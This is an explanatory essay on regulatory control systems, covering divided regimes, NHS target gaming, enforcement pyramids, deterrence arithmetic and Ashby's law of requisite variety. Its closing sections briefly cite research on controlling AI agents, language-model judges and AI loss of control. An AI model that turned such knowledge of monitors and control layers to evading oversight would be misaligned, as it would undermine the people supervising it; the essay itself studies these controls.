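Parliament wrote the dog ban, ministers can extend it, the police look for banned dogs, and the courts decide what happens to them. Scott, in *Regulating Everything*, contrasts this usual division of tasks with biology, where a single organism often sets its own norm, detects departures from it and corrects them. The human body, for example, keeps its own temperature near 37 °C, partly by sweating.

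Regulatory regimes are often divided among different bodies, largely for constitutional reasons. People generally expect elected representatives to make the law and independent judges to punish those who break it, so a government that creates an agency often gives it only the job of monitoring compliance. Conflicts of interest can divide a regime further. When Ireland opened its telephone market to competition, the state still had a financial stake in the dominant company. European law therefore required a regulator independent of the ministry, so that new companies would face fair competition.

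Scott points out that a new regulatory agency is a cheap way for a government to signal that it is acting, because rules cost the state far less than welfare programmes. In the 1980s Ireland had 47 agencies whose main function was regulation, and by 2012 it had 83. Scott thinks people expect too much of these agencies. An agency may have so much power outside ministers' control that it looks illegitimate, yet still be unable to detect unsafe banks or food, or to correct the problems it does detect.

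The United States has all-in-one agencies, which scholars have called "governments in miniature". If an agency's inspectors discover that firms are exploiting a gap in a rule, the agency can start to close it without waiting for a legislature to act. But a firm may reasonably object when the same organisation writes the rule, investigates the breach and imposes the penalty.

An agency that holds all these powers may not use them. In 2004 Ireland let its financial regulator impose penalties without going to court, but the regulator rarely used this power at first. Regulation became more intrusive only after the financial crisis exposed its weaknesses. Scott cites research from many countries showing that agencies tend to use formal sanctions sparingly and prefer to educate and advise.

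An agency that has to go to court takes the court's habits into account long before any trial. The agency mostly wants to change outcomes, such as the amount of waste in a river, while a judge is more concerned with the integrity of the legal system. If breaches of a regulation are crimes, officials tend to prosecute only the kinds of case they expect criminal courts to approve of. A firm that keeps making small, accidental breaches may therefore never face a judge, even if it does more damage in total than one that breaks the law once on purpose.

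### What is lost at the joins

A regime can have a sensible standard, capable inspectors and adequate penalties and still fail because these components are not linked. *The Government of Risk*, quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(3)* (2019), states that linking them is "often the Achilles heel of control systems".

Rothstein (2002), in *Neglected Risk Regulation*, studied what happens to a policy between the people who set a standard and the inspectors who are supposed to check it. He uses *institutional attenuation* to mean processes within organisations that make inspectors less aware of a risk, or make the rules about it seem less important to them. His clearest example is radon at work, which was estimated to cause 250 cancers a year, a number similar to deaths from workplace accidents, although some scientists think such estimates are too high.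 Legal controls had existed since 1985, but an expert at the radiation advisory body told him informally that fewer than 10,000 of 110,000 workplaces in England and Wales had been tested, and that testing the rest would take more than twenty years at the current rate.

Rothstein's interviews suggest several reasons why inspectors gave radon little attention. Most health and safety inspectors were generalists who looked for hazards they could see, such as badly stored gas cylinders. Radon is invisible, needs special equipment to detect and is not tied to any particular trade. Inspectors usually left radiation to a handful of specialists, who concentrated on hospitals, nuclear sites and other places with artificial sources. Inspectors also saw less fault in an employer who had failed to deal with a naturally occurring gas than in one who had created a danger. Their careers gave them little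 reason to pursue radon either, since there was "not a lot of kudos in pushing radon", as one senior official put it.

The other parts of the regime worked reasonably well by comparison. A radon test cost about £160 on average and repairs about £1,500. When one council in the Midlands asked 500 businesses to test, it had to serve enforcement notices on only 18, so most firms were willing to comply once they were told about the problem. An official said that field inspectors became interested when they heard how many deaths radon caused. The experts already had that figure, but it had not reached the inspectors.

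Dividing a regime between bodies also makes it easier for them to avoid blame. In the benzene regime, pollution came from both national and local roads, so central government and local authorities could each blame the other for a missed target. Hood and Rothstein found that organisations often responded to outside demands in ways that protected their own purposes. As a result, a regime can become harder for an ordinary citizen to follow even as every organisation in it becomes more open.

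Blame avoidance sometimes improves the links between a regime's components. After a 1997 law required the police to keep a register of child sex offenders, an officer who mishandled a released offender was easier to blame. The police responded by involving probation officers, housing officials and social workers in their decisions. This spread the responsibility if something went wrong, and it led agencies that had rarely shared information to do so. However, cautious officials classed many offenders as high risk, and a few councils refused to house them. Still, the regime gained better information about offenders, even though the motive had little to do with protecting children.

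### Regulation by algorithm

Software can put the three components back into one system. In *Algorithmic regulation* (2018), the legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the title phrase for decision-making systems that manage a risk or alter behaviour by continually collecting data and computing what to do with it. She classifies these systems by which of two forms each component of the control model takes.

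| Component | One form | The other form |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | The standard is fixed | The standard adapts |
| Information-gathering | The system uses data about what has happened | The system predicts what will happen |
| Behaviour-modification | The system acts automatically | The system recommends an action to a person |

Each of the three components has two options, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms. Suppose, for example, that a speed camera photographs any car travelling at more than 30 miles an hour and a computer sends the owner a fine. The standard is fixed, the data are about the past, and the action is automatic. If the computer instead passes the photograph to a police officer who decides what to do, only the action component has changed. If the limit also falls whenever traffic is heavy, the standard component has changed as well. If the system uses past journeys to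 predict who will speed tomorrow, it becomes pre-emptive rather than reactive, in Yeung's terms, and someone may receive a warning before doing anything wrong.

The classification helps identify which component an objection concerns. People who dislike an automatic fine may accept the same camera if an officer reviews the picture, but human review will not resolve an objection to prediction. However, because the classification allows only two options per component, its eight forms leave out intermediate cases. For example, a recommendation that officials accept 99 times in 100 is closer to automatic action than to advice.

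Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht renamed the scheme's three components *representation*, *direction* and *intervention*, and subdivided each. An early version of their framework, in the conference proceedings *Critical Issues in Science, Technology and Society Studies* (2018), helps to explain the first name. It treats knowledge as something people construct by choosing what to record and how to model it, whereas "information-gathering" suggests that the facts already exist and only need to be collected. The framework draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour's work on records that can be moved without changing. A map, for example, lets an official in the capital control land they have never visited. Machine learning goes further by turning many different aspects of a situation into numbers that a computer can compare.

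Eyert and colleagues applied the framework to Uber, whose app matches passengers with drivers. The word "representation" suits this case because passengers' ratings of drivers, from one to five stars, record opinions rather than neutral information. Those opinions may depend on the traffic or the driver's accent as well as on the driving. Eyert and colleagues concluded that the framework was useful both for assessing digital regulation and for thinking about alternatives to it. Uber is a favourable case, however, because one company designs the app, collects the data and decides who may keep driving. A regime such as the one for dogs would be a harder test, because its three components belong to bodies that barely share any data.

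Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) assessed the concept in *Algorithmic regulation*, an essay introducing a collection of studies that used it. They judged it "valuable and maturing" and thought the other contributors had added substance to its "skeletal" early form. Yeung was assessing her own idea, so the verdict is not independent, but the essay is fairly specific about what had changed since she first submitted it in 2016. Research on algorithms had grown enormously, governments were using such systems much more, and policymakers had become far more willing to regulate them. Ulbricht and Yeung also limited the concept to systems designed for a regulatory purpose. Like Black's definition of regulation, this excludes the many ways software influences people without anyone intending it.

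During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments introduced phone apps to trace the contacts of infected people. The apps did much less to control the virus than their supporters had expected. Some promoters had presented the technology as a precise and almost instant solution. But a contact-tracing app is mainly a detector. It can register that two phones were close together for a quarter of an hour, but this slows an epidemic only if the phone's owner sees the alert, believes it and can afford to stay at home.

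## Whether regulated organisations can be steered this way

Critics of the control model doubt that organisations respond to steering as a room responds to a thermostat. The owner of a phone can ignore a contact-tracing alert, and a firm can respond to an inspector's notice in ways that nobody intended. Critics have disputed all four of the model's premises: that there is a goal, that someone can observe departures from it, that action changes behaviour in the intended direction, and that a single actor closes the loop by acting on what it learns.

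### Goals that change

The aims of regulation are rarely as settled as the setting on a thermostat. A statute may call for both cheap and clean electricity, and leave an agency to decide how much of one to give up for the other. British drinking water in the 1980s was, in effect, subject to two different standards for pesticides, the European limit and the looser limits that ministers accepted.

Scott (2010) takes the objection further in *Reflexive Governance, Regulation and Meta-Regulation*. Regulators, firms and campaign groups depend on one another, so they reshape a regime's objectives while carrying it out. Scott therefore suggests that regulation is more a problem of learning than of control. Before the 2008 financial crisis, governments and banks thought regulators had broadly suitable powers, but neither had understood how far banks, and the national regimes that oversaw them, depended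 on each other. Enforcing the existing rules more strictly might have done little about a danger they did not address.

A system can still exercise control when its goal changes, as a thermostat does when people turn it up or down. A regime needs a second, slower loop in which someone compares its results with what people want and revises the standard. Deciding who should revise it is harder. Scott acknowledges that democratic theory gives this job to elected politicians, and that wider participation can favour whoever already has the most power.

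### Targets in English health care

Observation is difficult because people who know a regulator is measuring them may change what they do or report. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood examined this problem in England's National Health Service (NHS). The government set measurable targets, monitored results and attached consequences to them, which together formed a control system. Bevan, a management scientist, had helped to develop the system they criticised.

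From 2001 the government published an annual rating, from zero to three stars, for each NHS trust (a local body such as a hospital or ambulance service). The rating combined a few key targets with a wider set of indicators, about fifty in all. Falling well short of one key target could be enough for a zero. According to a later study, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, an ambulance trust that did so received six penalty points, which meant no stars. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror", chief executives of zero-star trusts risked losing their jobs, while three-star trusts earned more freedom from oversight.

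The other countries of the UK did not publish such ratings, which created a natural experiment. The table combines figures from the main article with figures from *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a shorter piece for doctors.

| Measure | England, earlier | England, later | Elsewhere in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients who spent over 4 hours in the department | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April to June 2004) | No comparison |
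| Ambulance trusts that reached over 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | 1 of 17 (1999–2000) | 14 of 17 (2004–05) | Welsh service reached about 50% of calls (2001–04) |
| Patients who had waited over 12 months for a planned admission | 67,000 (March 1998) | 24 (March 2005) | 16% of the waiting list in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland (March 2003) |

Reported waiting times in Wales and Northern Ireland also fell sharply after 2003. Bevan and Hood suggest that the English ratings put pressure on the other countries, but another cause may have been operating by then.

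Some of the reported improvement came from *gaming*, which means meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or letting performance slip where no target applies. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of responses falls unevenly as the minutes pass, but some trusts' records had a sudden spike at eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that trusts counted as life-threatening also ranged from fewer than 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds.

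The most serious harm occurred in care that nobody was measuring. An eye service in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients are thought to have lost their vision over two years as a result. The star ratings also left out most of what matters about the quality of treatment, and one study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

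When a trust reported that it had met a target, the government could not tell whether all was well or whether the trust had neglected work that nobody measured, met the target without serving its purpose, or falsified the figures.

Changing how a target works can replace one kind of gaming with another. Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output, so sensible factory managers avoided exceeding the plan by much. A fixed target for everyone removes that incentive, but it gives managers who are already doing better a reason to let their performance fall towards it.

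Emergency waits probably did get shorter, though the official figures made them look better than they were. In 2004–05 those figures put 96 per cent of patients within the four-hour limit. In independent patient surveys, only 77 per cent reported waits within the limit, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of the organisations examined, but nobody had audited the whole system.

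Bevan and Hood doubted that anyone would want to return to the level of performance before the targets. Later research mostly supports them on waiting times. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?* reports that studies consistently found shorter waits, though researchers still disagree about the effect on patients' health. But the gains did not last, and most English emergency departments have missed the target in most periods since 2016, according to *Service evaluation of 'GP at Door' of accident and emergency services*.

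### Contrived randomness

One remedy for gaming is to make measurement harder to predict. Hood used the term *contrived randomness* for control that deliberately relies on chance. Scott's examples are moving tax officials between posts at random and inspecting schools or prisons without warning. In Hood's scheme of four organisational cultures, contrived randomness belongs to the fatalist one, in which people can neither predict nor resist what happens to them.

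Some English hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Suppose the government measures one week a year. If it announces the week in advance, a hospital can pass by making an effort for only those seven days. If it picks the week by lottery after the year ends, a hospital that makes an effort in only one week has a 1 in 52 chance of choosing the right one.

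Bevan and Hood argue that this need not make the system secretive. A government can explain in advance how the lottery works and publish the results afterwards, as long as nobody knows the outcome of the draw while it still matters. They also recommend proper audits of the data and more visits in person. When inspectors visit nursing homes in the United States and Australia, they nearly always get a useful tip from a member of staff that statistics would not have given them.

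The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, shows why a detector that works on old data may fail in use. A statistical check on deaths in his practice would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he had reason to think he was suspected. If he had known the threshold for an alert, he would probably have stayed below it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem with the money supply. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

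Random checks make it harder to prepare for an inspection, but they do not help an inspector who is checking the wrong thing. A surprise count of new patients at the Bristol eye service would not have detected the cancelled follow-up appointments.

### Why law may not produce the intended change

Even a regulator with perfect information may fail to change behaviour as it intends. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the legal scholar Gunther Teubner explained this with the idea of *autopoiesis*, a biological term for self-production. A living cell makes its own parts. In their theory, law, politics and the economy likewise reproduce themselves, each through its own kind of communication.

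According to Scott, the theory treats these systems as open to facts from outside but closed in how they process them. Law sorts actions into legal and illegal, while a business mostly judges them by cost. *Law as an autopoietic system* (Teubner 1993) describes law's relation to the rest of society as interference between separate networks of communication. A new statute can therefore disturb an industry but cannot determine how the industry responds.

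Teubner's *regulatory trilemma* describes three ways in which regulatory law can fail:

- **Law has no effect.** Suppose that a court fines a factory for discharging dirty water, and the factory's accountants enter the fine as a running cost. The court has declared the discharge illegal, but the managers have learned only its price, and the river stays dirty.
- **Law damages what it regulates.** Scott describes a utility regulator that settles most matters by negotiation. When new firms enter the market, they are readier to dispute its decisions, so lawyers draft more of the documents and judges settle more of the arguments. The judges rely on general principles of contract or administrative law, and the industry becomes less able to work out its own solutions.
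- **Law damages itself.** An agency that prosecutes traders for misleading customers would get more convictions if it did not have to prove intent. Scott, in *Analysing Regulatory Space*, notes that courts have often resisted this. If judges instead convicted careful shopkeepers whenever it suited the agency, a criminal conviction would come to mean much less.

Blankenburg's *The Poverty of Evolutionism* (1984) criticised Teubner for tying proposals for legal reform to grand theories of social evolution. In his reply, *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, Teubner complained that Blankenburg used "legal system" sometimes to mean norms and decisions, and sometimes everything people communicate about law. The distinction matters for regulation because, although legal doctrine may well develop by its own logic, an inspectorate employs engineers as well as lawyers, and large firms have legal departments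 that turn statutes into instructions for managers.

The theory does allow for systems that fit together well, as contract law and market exchange often do, which Teubner calls structural coupling. But it is hard to predict where coupling will occur, and Scott admits that the theory is very difficult to sell as a policy tool. A strong version, in which law never reliably changes behaviour, is also hard to reconcile with how much British water companies spent on meeting pesticide rules. The trilemma is more useful as a list of side effects to watch for.

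### Working with existing pressures

If direct orders work badly, a government can instead tilt the balance between forces that already oppose each other, which Dunsire calls *collibration*. In a factory, for example, managers may want faster production while the union wants safer machines. A law that lets unions enforce safety rules strengthens one side, and the government does not have to specify a guard for every machine. The government still has to decide which side needs help and notice if it has given too much. Collibration also requires an opposing force to strengthen, and a risk such as radon may have no organised opponents.

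Another approach is to regulate how organisations regulate themselves. Teubner's version, which he called "reflexive law" in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), sets up and corrects self-regulation instead of dictating results. In 1982 the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, and a public agency approves them and checks that the firm follows them. AI developers' own safety frameworks raise similar questions.

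This saves the state from writing detailed standards for businesses it understands poorly, but it makes gathering information harder. Scott points out in *The regulatory state and beyond* that the state has to verify more as well as trust more, which takes considerable expertise. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Project XL offered lighter regulation to firms that designed their own schemes. It appears to have failed because approval was slow, officials kept asking for more information and parts of the bureaucracy resisted.

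The best-known proposal of this kind is the *enforcement pyramid*, from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Braithwaite and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier found that Australian regulators preferred persuasion, and the pyramid turns that preference into a strategy. A regulator starts at the base with education and advice, moves up to warnings and fines if a firm does not comply, and may finally prosecute the firm or take away its licence. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. Firms have a reason to settle early because they know the regulator can go further.

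Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007 provides most of the steps in an enforcement pyramid. The regulator can advise and warn, then issue a compliance notice, seek a written promise, obtain a prohibition order, demand a fixed payment and finally prosecute. Scott calls a regime without the middle steps a "broken pyramid". If an agency can only warn a business or close it down, nobody will believe that it would close one for a minor breach such as a late form.

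The pyramid partly answers the objection that regulators cannot predict how firms will react. The regulator does not need to know in advance whether a firm is well-meaning, calculating or incompetent, because it can try a mild measure and see how the firm responds. This is the kind of feedback a thermostat uses. However, some harms are too severe for a regulator to wait for the result.

Few agencies control a whole pyramid, since legislatures and courts usually keep some of the powers. Even agencies with a range of sanctions may not escalate through them step by step. One study that Scott cites found that safety inspectors who seemed to use a pyramid in fact mostly gave advice on routine visits and punished firms after injuries. Japan is also a problem for the theory, because self-regulation there seems to work without much threat of state intervention. Lawyers object that the pyramid lets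 regulators treat identical breaches differently. Publishing an enforcement policy makes such differences easier to predict and challenge but does not remove them.

### Control without a single controller

The components of a regulatory regime are usually spread across different bodies, unlike a thermostat's single dial, thermometer and switch. Black uses *decentred regulation* for an approach that no longer puts the state at the centre of the analysis. Scott uses Hood's four resources to explain why the state often lacks control. Firms also have information, money and organisation, and sometimes legal authority, so a regulator frequently has to negotiate with them. New Zealand privatised its telephone company without creating an industry-specific regulator, and an official inquiry later concluded that the company had in effect become the market's regulator.

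Scott's idea of the *post-regulatory state* broadens this argument. He calls it "a state of mind" rather than a kind of government. It means looking for control that does not depend on the state or its laws. Besides hierarchy, he identifies community, competition and design as bases of control. A trade association can shame a member, customers can leave a careless firm, and a concrete bollard can stop people parking. Businesses can also act as controllers. Insurers can insist on safety measures, and large companies can set standards for their suppliers by contract.

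Scott admits that governments often move the other way, and disasters such as the collapse of the American energy company Enron tend to produce stricter rules and stronger agencies. There are exceptions, such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, after which British safety regulation relied more on the oil companies' own management.

The objection holds against a model with a single controller, but Hood and his co-authors had already abandoned that model when they studied whole regimes. Divided control makes regulatory capture harder, because a firm has to win over several bodies instead of one. But it also creates a risk that no single body will notice when the control loop is broken.

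### Regulators protect themselves too

Regulators also have their own interests, which the comparison with a thermostat leaves out. In *Colonised by Risk*, Rothstein (2006) summarises an argument he developed with Michael Huber and George Gaskell. They distinguish *societal risks*, such as threats to health or the environment, from *institutional risks* to the regulator itself, such as legal claims, public blame or loss of reputation.

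Independent agencies cannot rely on an elected minister to justify their decisions, and they have come under growing scrutiny. They have therefore had to record failures, anticipate new ones and defend what they do. Describing a task in terms of risk helps agencies defend their work. If a probation service says in advance that a small proportion of offenders will commit new crimes, one such crime does not prove that the service failed. Rothstein and his colleagues call this process *risk colonisation*. It has turned probation, mental health and child welfare, which people did not usually think of as risk problems, into matters of risk management.

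The regulator may therefore be running two control loops, one to protect the public and one to protect itself. Sometimes the same action serves both, but an official may spend an afternoon documenting a decision instead of visiting a dangerous site. The NHS targets created a similar conflict, because the government wanted to report success and so had little reason to look for gaming. Bevan and Hood compare this to Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put his telescope to his blind eye.

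Rothstein supports the argument with examples rather than measurements, so he does not show how often self-protection harms the public. Less scrutiny would not necessarily be better, either. He notes that failures can go unnoticed for too long in loosely supervised regimes, as when officials failed to enforce controls on BSE (mad cow disease) in British slaughterhouses in the early 1990s.

### A checklist of functions

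Despite these objections, the control model is still useful as a checklist of functions that something must perform, though not as a description of a machine. Even Scott's account of the post-regulatory state keeps the three components. Scott looks for variety in standards, ways of monitoring and means of correction, without assuming that a government provides any of them.

Governments use airlines to control immigration. The state decides which documents a passenger needs, and the airline checks them at the gate and refuses to carry anyone who lacks them. Although the work is divided, it is easy to say who performs each function. If a government fines airlines for carrying people without the right papers but does nothing when they turn away people who have them, staff will probably be too strict.

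Anyone using the checklist has to identify each component and also ask what the people who perform its function would gain by performing it badly. The NHS had plenty of detectors, but the trusts themselves supplied much of the data, and their managers' jobs depended on what it showed.

Some forms of control seem to need fewer than three components. A bollard keeps cars off a pavement without anyone or anything detecting them. But it cannot respond to circumstances, so it also stops an ambulance. Someone still has to decide where it should stand and find out whether it is blocking the wrong vehicles.

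## How to tell which component is weakest

The checklist can show that a regime lacks a register or a sanction, but not which gap matters most. People also use "weakest" in three senses, and each can point to a different component.

A component may be the *least developed*, having the fewest of the staff, powers and procedures it needs. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act this was information-gathering, since nobody had to report an attack. Another may be the *most worth improving*, because improving it by a given amount would add most to control. A national count of dog attacks would have achieved little if ministers had gone on restricting the wrong dogs. A third may be the *first to fail* when those being regulated resist, as information-gathering did under the English hospital targets.

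An investigator can find the least developed component by comparing what a regime has with what it needs. The other two senses of "weakest" require an account of how the components combine. "Weakest component" usually means the one most worth improving, because that is what a government deciding where to spend money mostly wants to know.

### Components in series

Suppose that a standard covers a harmful practice with probability 0.8, inspectors detect it with probability 0.3, and officials get the firm to stop with probability 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples unless a source is named.) The regime stops the practice only if all three things happen. If they are independent, the probability of control is

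*C* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216

The regime therefore stops about 22 harmful practices in 100, even though two of its components work well. The table shows what happens if the government adds 0.1 to each component in turn.

| Improvement | Calculation | Control | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.027 |
| Detection, from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.288 | 0.072 |
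| Correction, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.024 |

Detection is the weakest component, and a modest improvement there adds three times as much as making correction perfect. The gain from improving one component is the size of the improvement multiplied by the other two probabilities, so an improvement of a given size always adds the most when made to the component with the lowest probability.

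This result depends on adding the same amount to each component. If one component were instead raised by a tenth of its current value, control would rise to about 0.238 whichever one was chosen. The best choice also depends on cost. If adding 0.1 to detection costs €40 million in laboratories and staff, and adding 0.1 to the standard costs €10 million in redrafting, then redrafting raises control by 0.0027 per million euros, while improving detection raises it by only 0.0018. In that case the government should start with the standard, even though detection is weaker.

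### When the components are not independent

Multiplying the three figures can mislead if they come from separate surveys. Suppose there are 100 harmful practices, of which the standard covers 80. Inspectors notice 30 of the 100, and officials correct nine-tenths of the covered practices that inspectors notice. If inspectors look only for breaches of existing rules, all 30 will be among the 80, and the regime stops 27. If the 20 uncovered practices are more conspicuous, inspectors may notice all 20 but only 10 of the covered ones, and the regime stops 9. The same three figures are therefore consistent with control of 0.27 or 0.09. To avoid this error, an investigator needs the detection rate among covered practices, which is 0.375 in the first case and 0.125 in the second.

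Improving one component can also overload the next. If the enforcement office can correct only 22 cases a year, doubling the number of inspectors will raise corrections from the original regime's 21.6 to at most 22. The stage with the least capacity then limits control, and money spent on other stages is largely wasted.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply this reasoning to companies that run AI agents. They score four layers of control and give the weakest more than half the weight, so that strong layers cannot make up for it. They advise companies to fund that layer first. Of the documented agent failures they reviewed, 82 per cent involved more than one layer. This is good evidence that the layers affect one another, but it does not show how much weight the weakest should have.

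The series model also assumes that acting on bad information does no harm. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested something close to this assumption by having a language model judge another system's answers, which that system then revised using the judge's comments. When the judge could not see the instructions that the answers had to follow, the share of requirements met fell from 84 to 70 per cent after revision. The share was 87 per cent when the system was told to revise without any comments, and 90 per cent when it received an accurate list of errors. Similarly, an inspectorate that acts firmly on false reports may make firms abandon sound practices, so stronger enforcement can make a regime with poor detectors worse.

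### Detection and punishment as substitutes

Penalties also influence firms that inspectors never visit, because managers can consider the likely cost of a breach in advance. Stigler (1974) explains in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that the expected punishment is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction has an expected cost of $100.

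Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €20 billion and the law allows fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million. If the chance of detection is 0.2 and detection always leads to the maximum fine, the expected fine is 0.2 × 600 = €120 million. A company that cares only about expected profit will break the rule if doing so saves more than that.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so one can substitute for the other. A fine of €1.2 billion with a 0.1 chance of detection has the same expected value, €120 million, as a fine of €300 million with a 0.4 chance. Large fines look cheaper than more detection. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, put the social cost of a fine at about zero, since somebody else receives what the offender pays, whereas catching more offenders takes police and courts.

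The chance of conviction and the size of the fine are exact substitutes only for offenders who are indifferent to risk. Becker showed that, for people who like risk, raising the chance of conviction by a given percentage deters more than raising the fine by the same percentage. The reverse is true for people who dislike risk. Early American studies of seven serious crimes usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect, but findings about crimes such as burglary and car theft may not apply well to company boards.

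*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example from Indian data protection law. Compliance costs a firm 100 million rupees a year. A breach would cost it 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in lost reputation, and there is a 15 per cent chance that a breach both occurs and leads to a sanction. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, so the firm complies, and would do so at any chance above about 3 per cent. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. But this conclusion depends on the assumed cost of compliance. If compliance cost ten times as much, the firm would break the law at a 15 per cent chance, and either better detection or a larger fine could make it comply.

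Detecting a breach is also easier than proving it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) assigns a separate probability to proving an error to the standard a court applies. If an agency can prove only half the breaches it detects, the expected fine of €120 million falls to €60 million. More data will not necessarily help. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record of an AI system's actions is useful for enforcement only if someone can read from it the fact the law depends on.

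Repeated breaches are easier to catch than single ones. If each breach has an independent 0.2 chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. But the chances are rarely independent. If a factory discharges through a pipe that nobody samples, the regulator is no more likely to detect the fifth discharge than the first.

### Where larger fines stop working

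Many laws cap fines. If the company above could save €150 million by breaking the rule and had a 0.2 chance of being caught, only a fine above €750 million would deter it. The 3 per cent cap limits the fine to €600 million, so the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 0.25. Even without a cap, a firm cannot pay more than it has, and no fine deters a firm that is certain its breach won't be found.

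Very heavy penalties for small breaches can encourage large ones. Stigler's example is a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars and so "had just as well take $5,000". Likewise, if an agency imposes its maximum fine for a late report, a firm that is already late risks no larger fine by falsifying it. Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, because it makes obeying the law less worthwhile.

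*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) simulated a contest between an auditor and an AI company that had to remove people's data from a trained model at their request. Above a certain level, larger fines added little to compliance. A government cannot learn from the simulation where that level is in practice.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem, because a fine may deter a company beforehand but cannot bring back anyone who dies in an epidemic. It also will not deter managers who wrongly believe their product is safe, since they do not expect to pay it. For harms like these, someone has to find and stop the dangerous practice in time, so a larger fine cannot replace a working detector.

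### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A regulator usually faces many kinds of disturbance but has a limited set of responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how this limits control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance determines the row, and the regulator, knowing the row, chooses a column. The outcome is the cell where they meet.

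Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, in its basic form, assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. If there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the regulator then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

Suppose a factory's untreated waste water can have twelve levels of solids, from 30 to 140 milligrams per litre in steps of 10. The operator can use zero, one or two filters, and each filter removes 10 milligrams per litre. The operator wants the level of solids in the discharged water to vary as little as possible.

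| Level before treatment | Filters used, in the same order | Level after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 40 or 50 | 0, 1 or 2 | 30 |
| 60, 70 or 80 | 0, 1 or 2 | 60 |
| 90, 100 or 110 | 0, 1 or 2 | 90 |
| 120, 130 or 140 | 0, 1 or 2 | 120 |

No operator could get fewer than these four outcomes. Each filter setting produces a given outcome for at most one of the twelve levels, so three settings can produce it for at most three levels, and covering all twelve takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. A fourth setting would lower the minimum to three.

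Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

In bits, twelve disturbances have a variety of about 3.58 and three responses about 1.58. The difference is 2 bits, or four outcomes.

A better filter that reduced every level to 5 milligrams would produce the same outcome every week with a single response. This does not violate the law, because the outcome 5 now appears twelve times in one column and the condition about columns is no longer met. Ashby extended the law to such cases by subtracting a further term for repeated outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, attributes this term to *buffering*. Regulators can also use buffers, such as a rule that keeps a dangerous chemical off a site, so that inspectors do not need a separate response for every way that workers might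 spill it. A regulator therefore does not always have to be as complicated as whatever it regulates.

### The limit set by information

A regulator can vary its response only as far as it can tell situations apart. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Suppose the factory's laboratory reports only "high" or "low". Two messages can trigger at most two filter settings, so the minimum number of outcomes rises from four to six. Buying more filters will not help until the laboratory sends more detailed reports.

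One of Ashby's exercises shows how to find the narrower channel. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter, or 576,000 bits a day in total. This is less than 6 per cent of the ten million needed for complete control. But the general can dictate only 500 bits of orders a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Hiring more signallers would not raise the limit, because the orders are already the narrower channel.

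A system's control is limited by the number of situations it can distinguish or the number of responses it can produce, whichever is smaller. In a regulatory regime, the signallers correspond to detectors and the orders to effectors. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents.

Kumar and colleagues found some experimental support for the importance of information. They compared three AI judges whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more. On one test of factual accuracy, a more capable judge could not make up for a missing source document. The best judge scored 0.587 without the document, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. Guessing would score 0.5.

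### What a regulator could do and what it will do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do. For example, a heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have settings that never let it run at full power. The paper argues that Ashby's law applies to effective variety.

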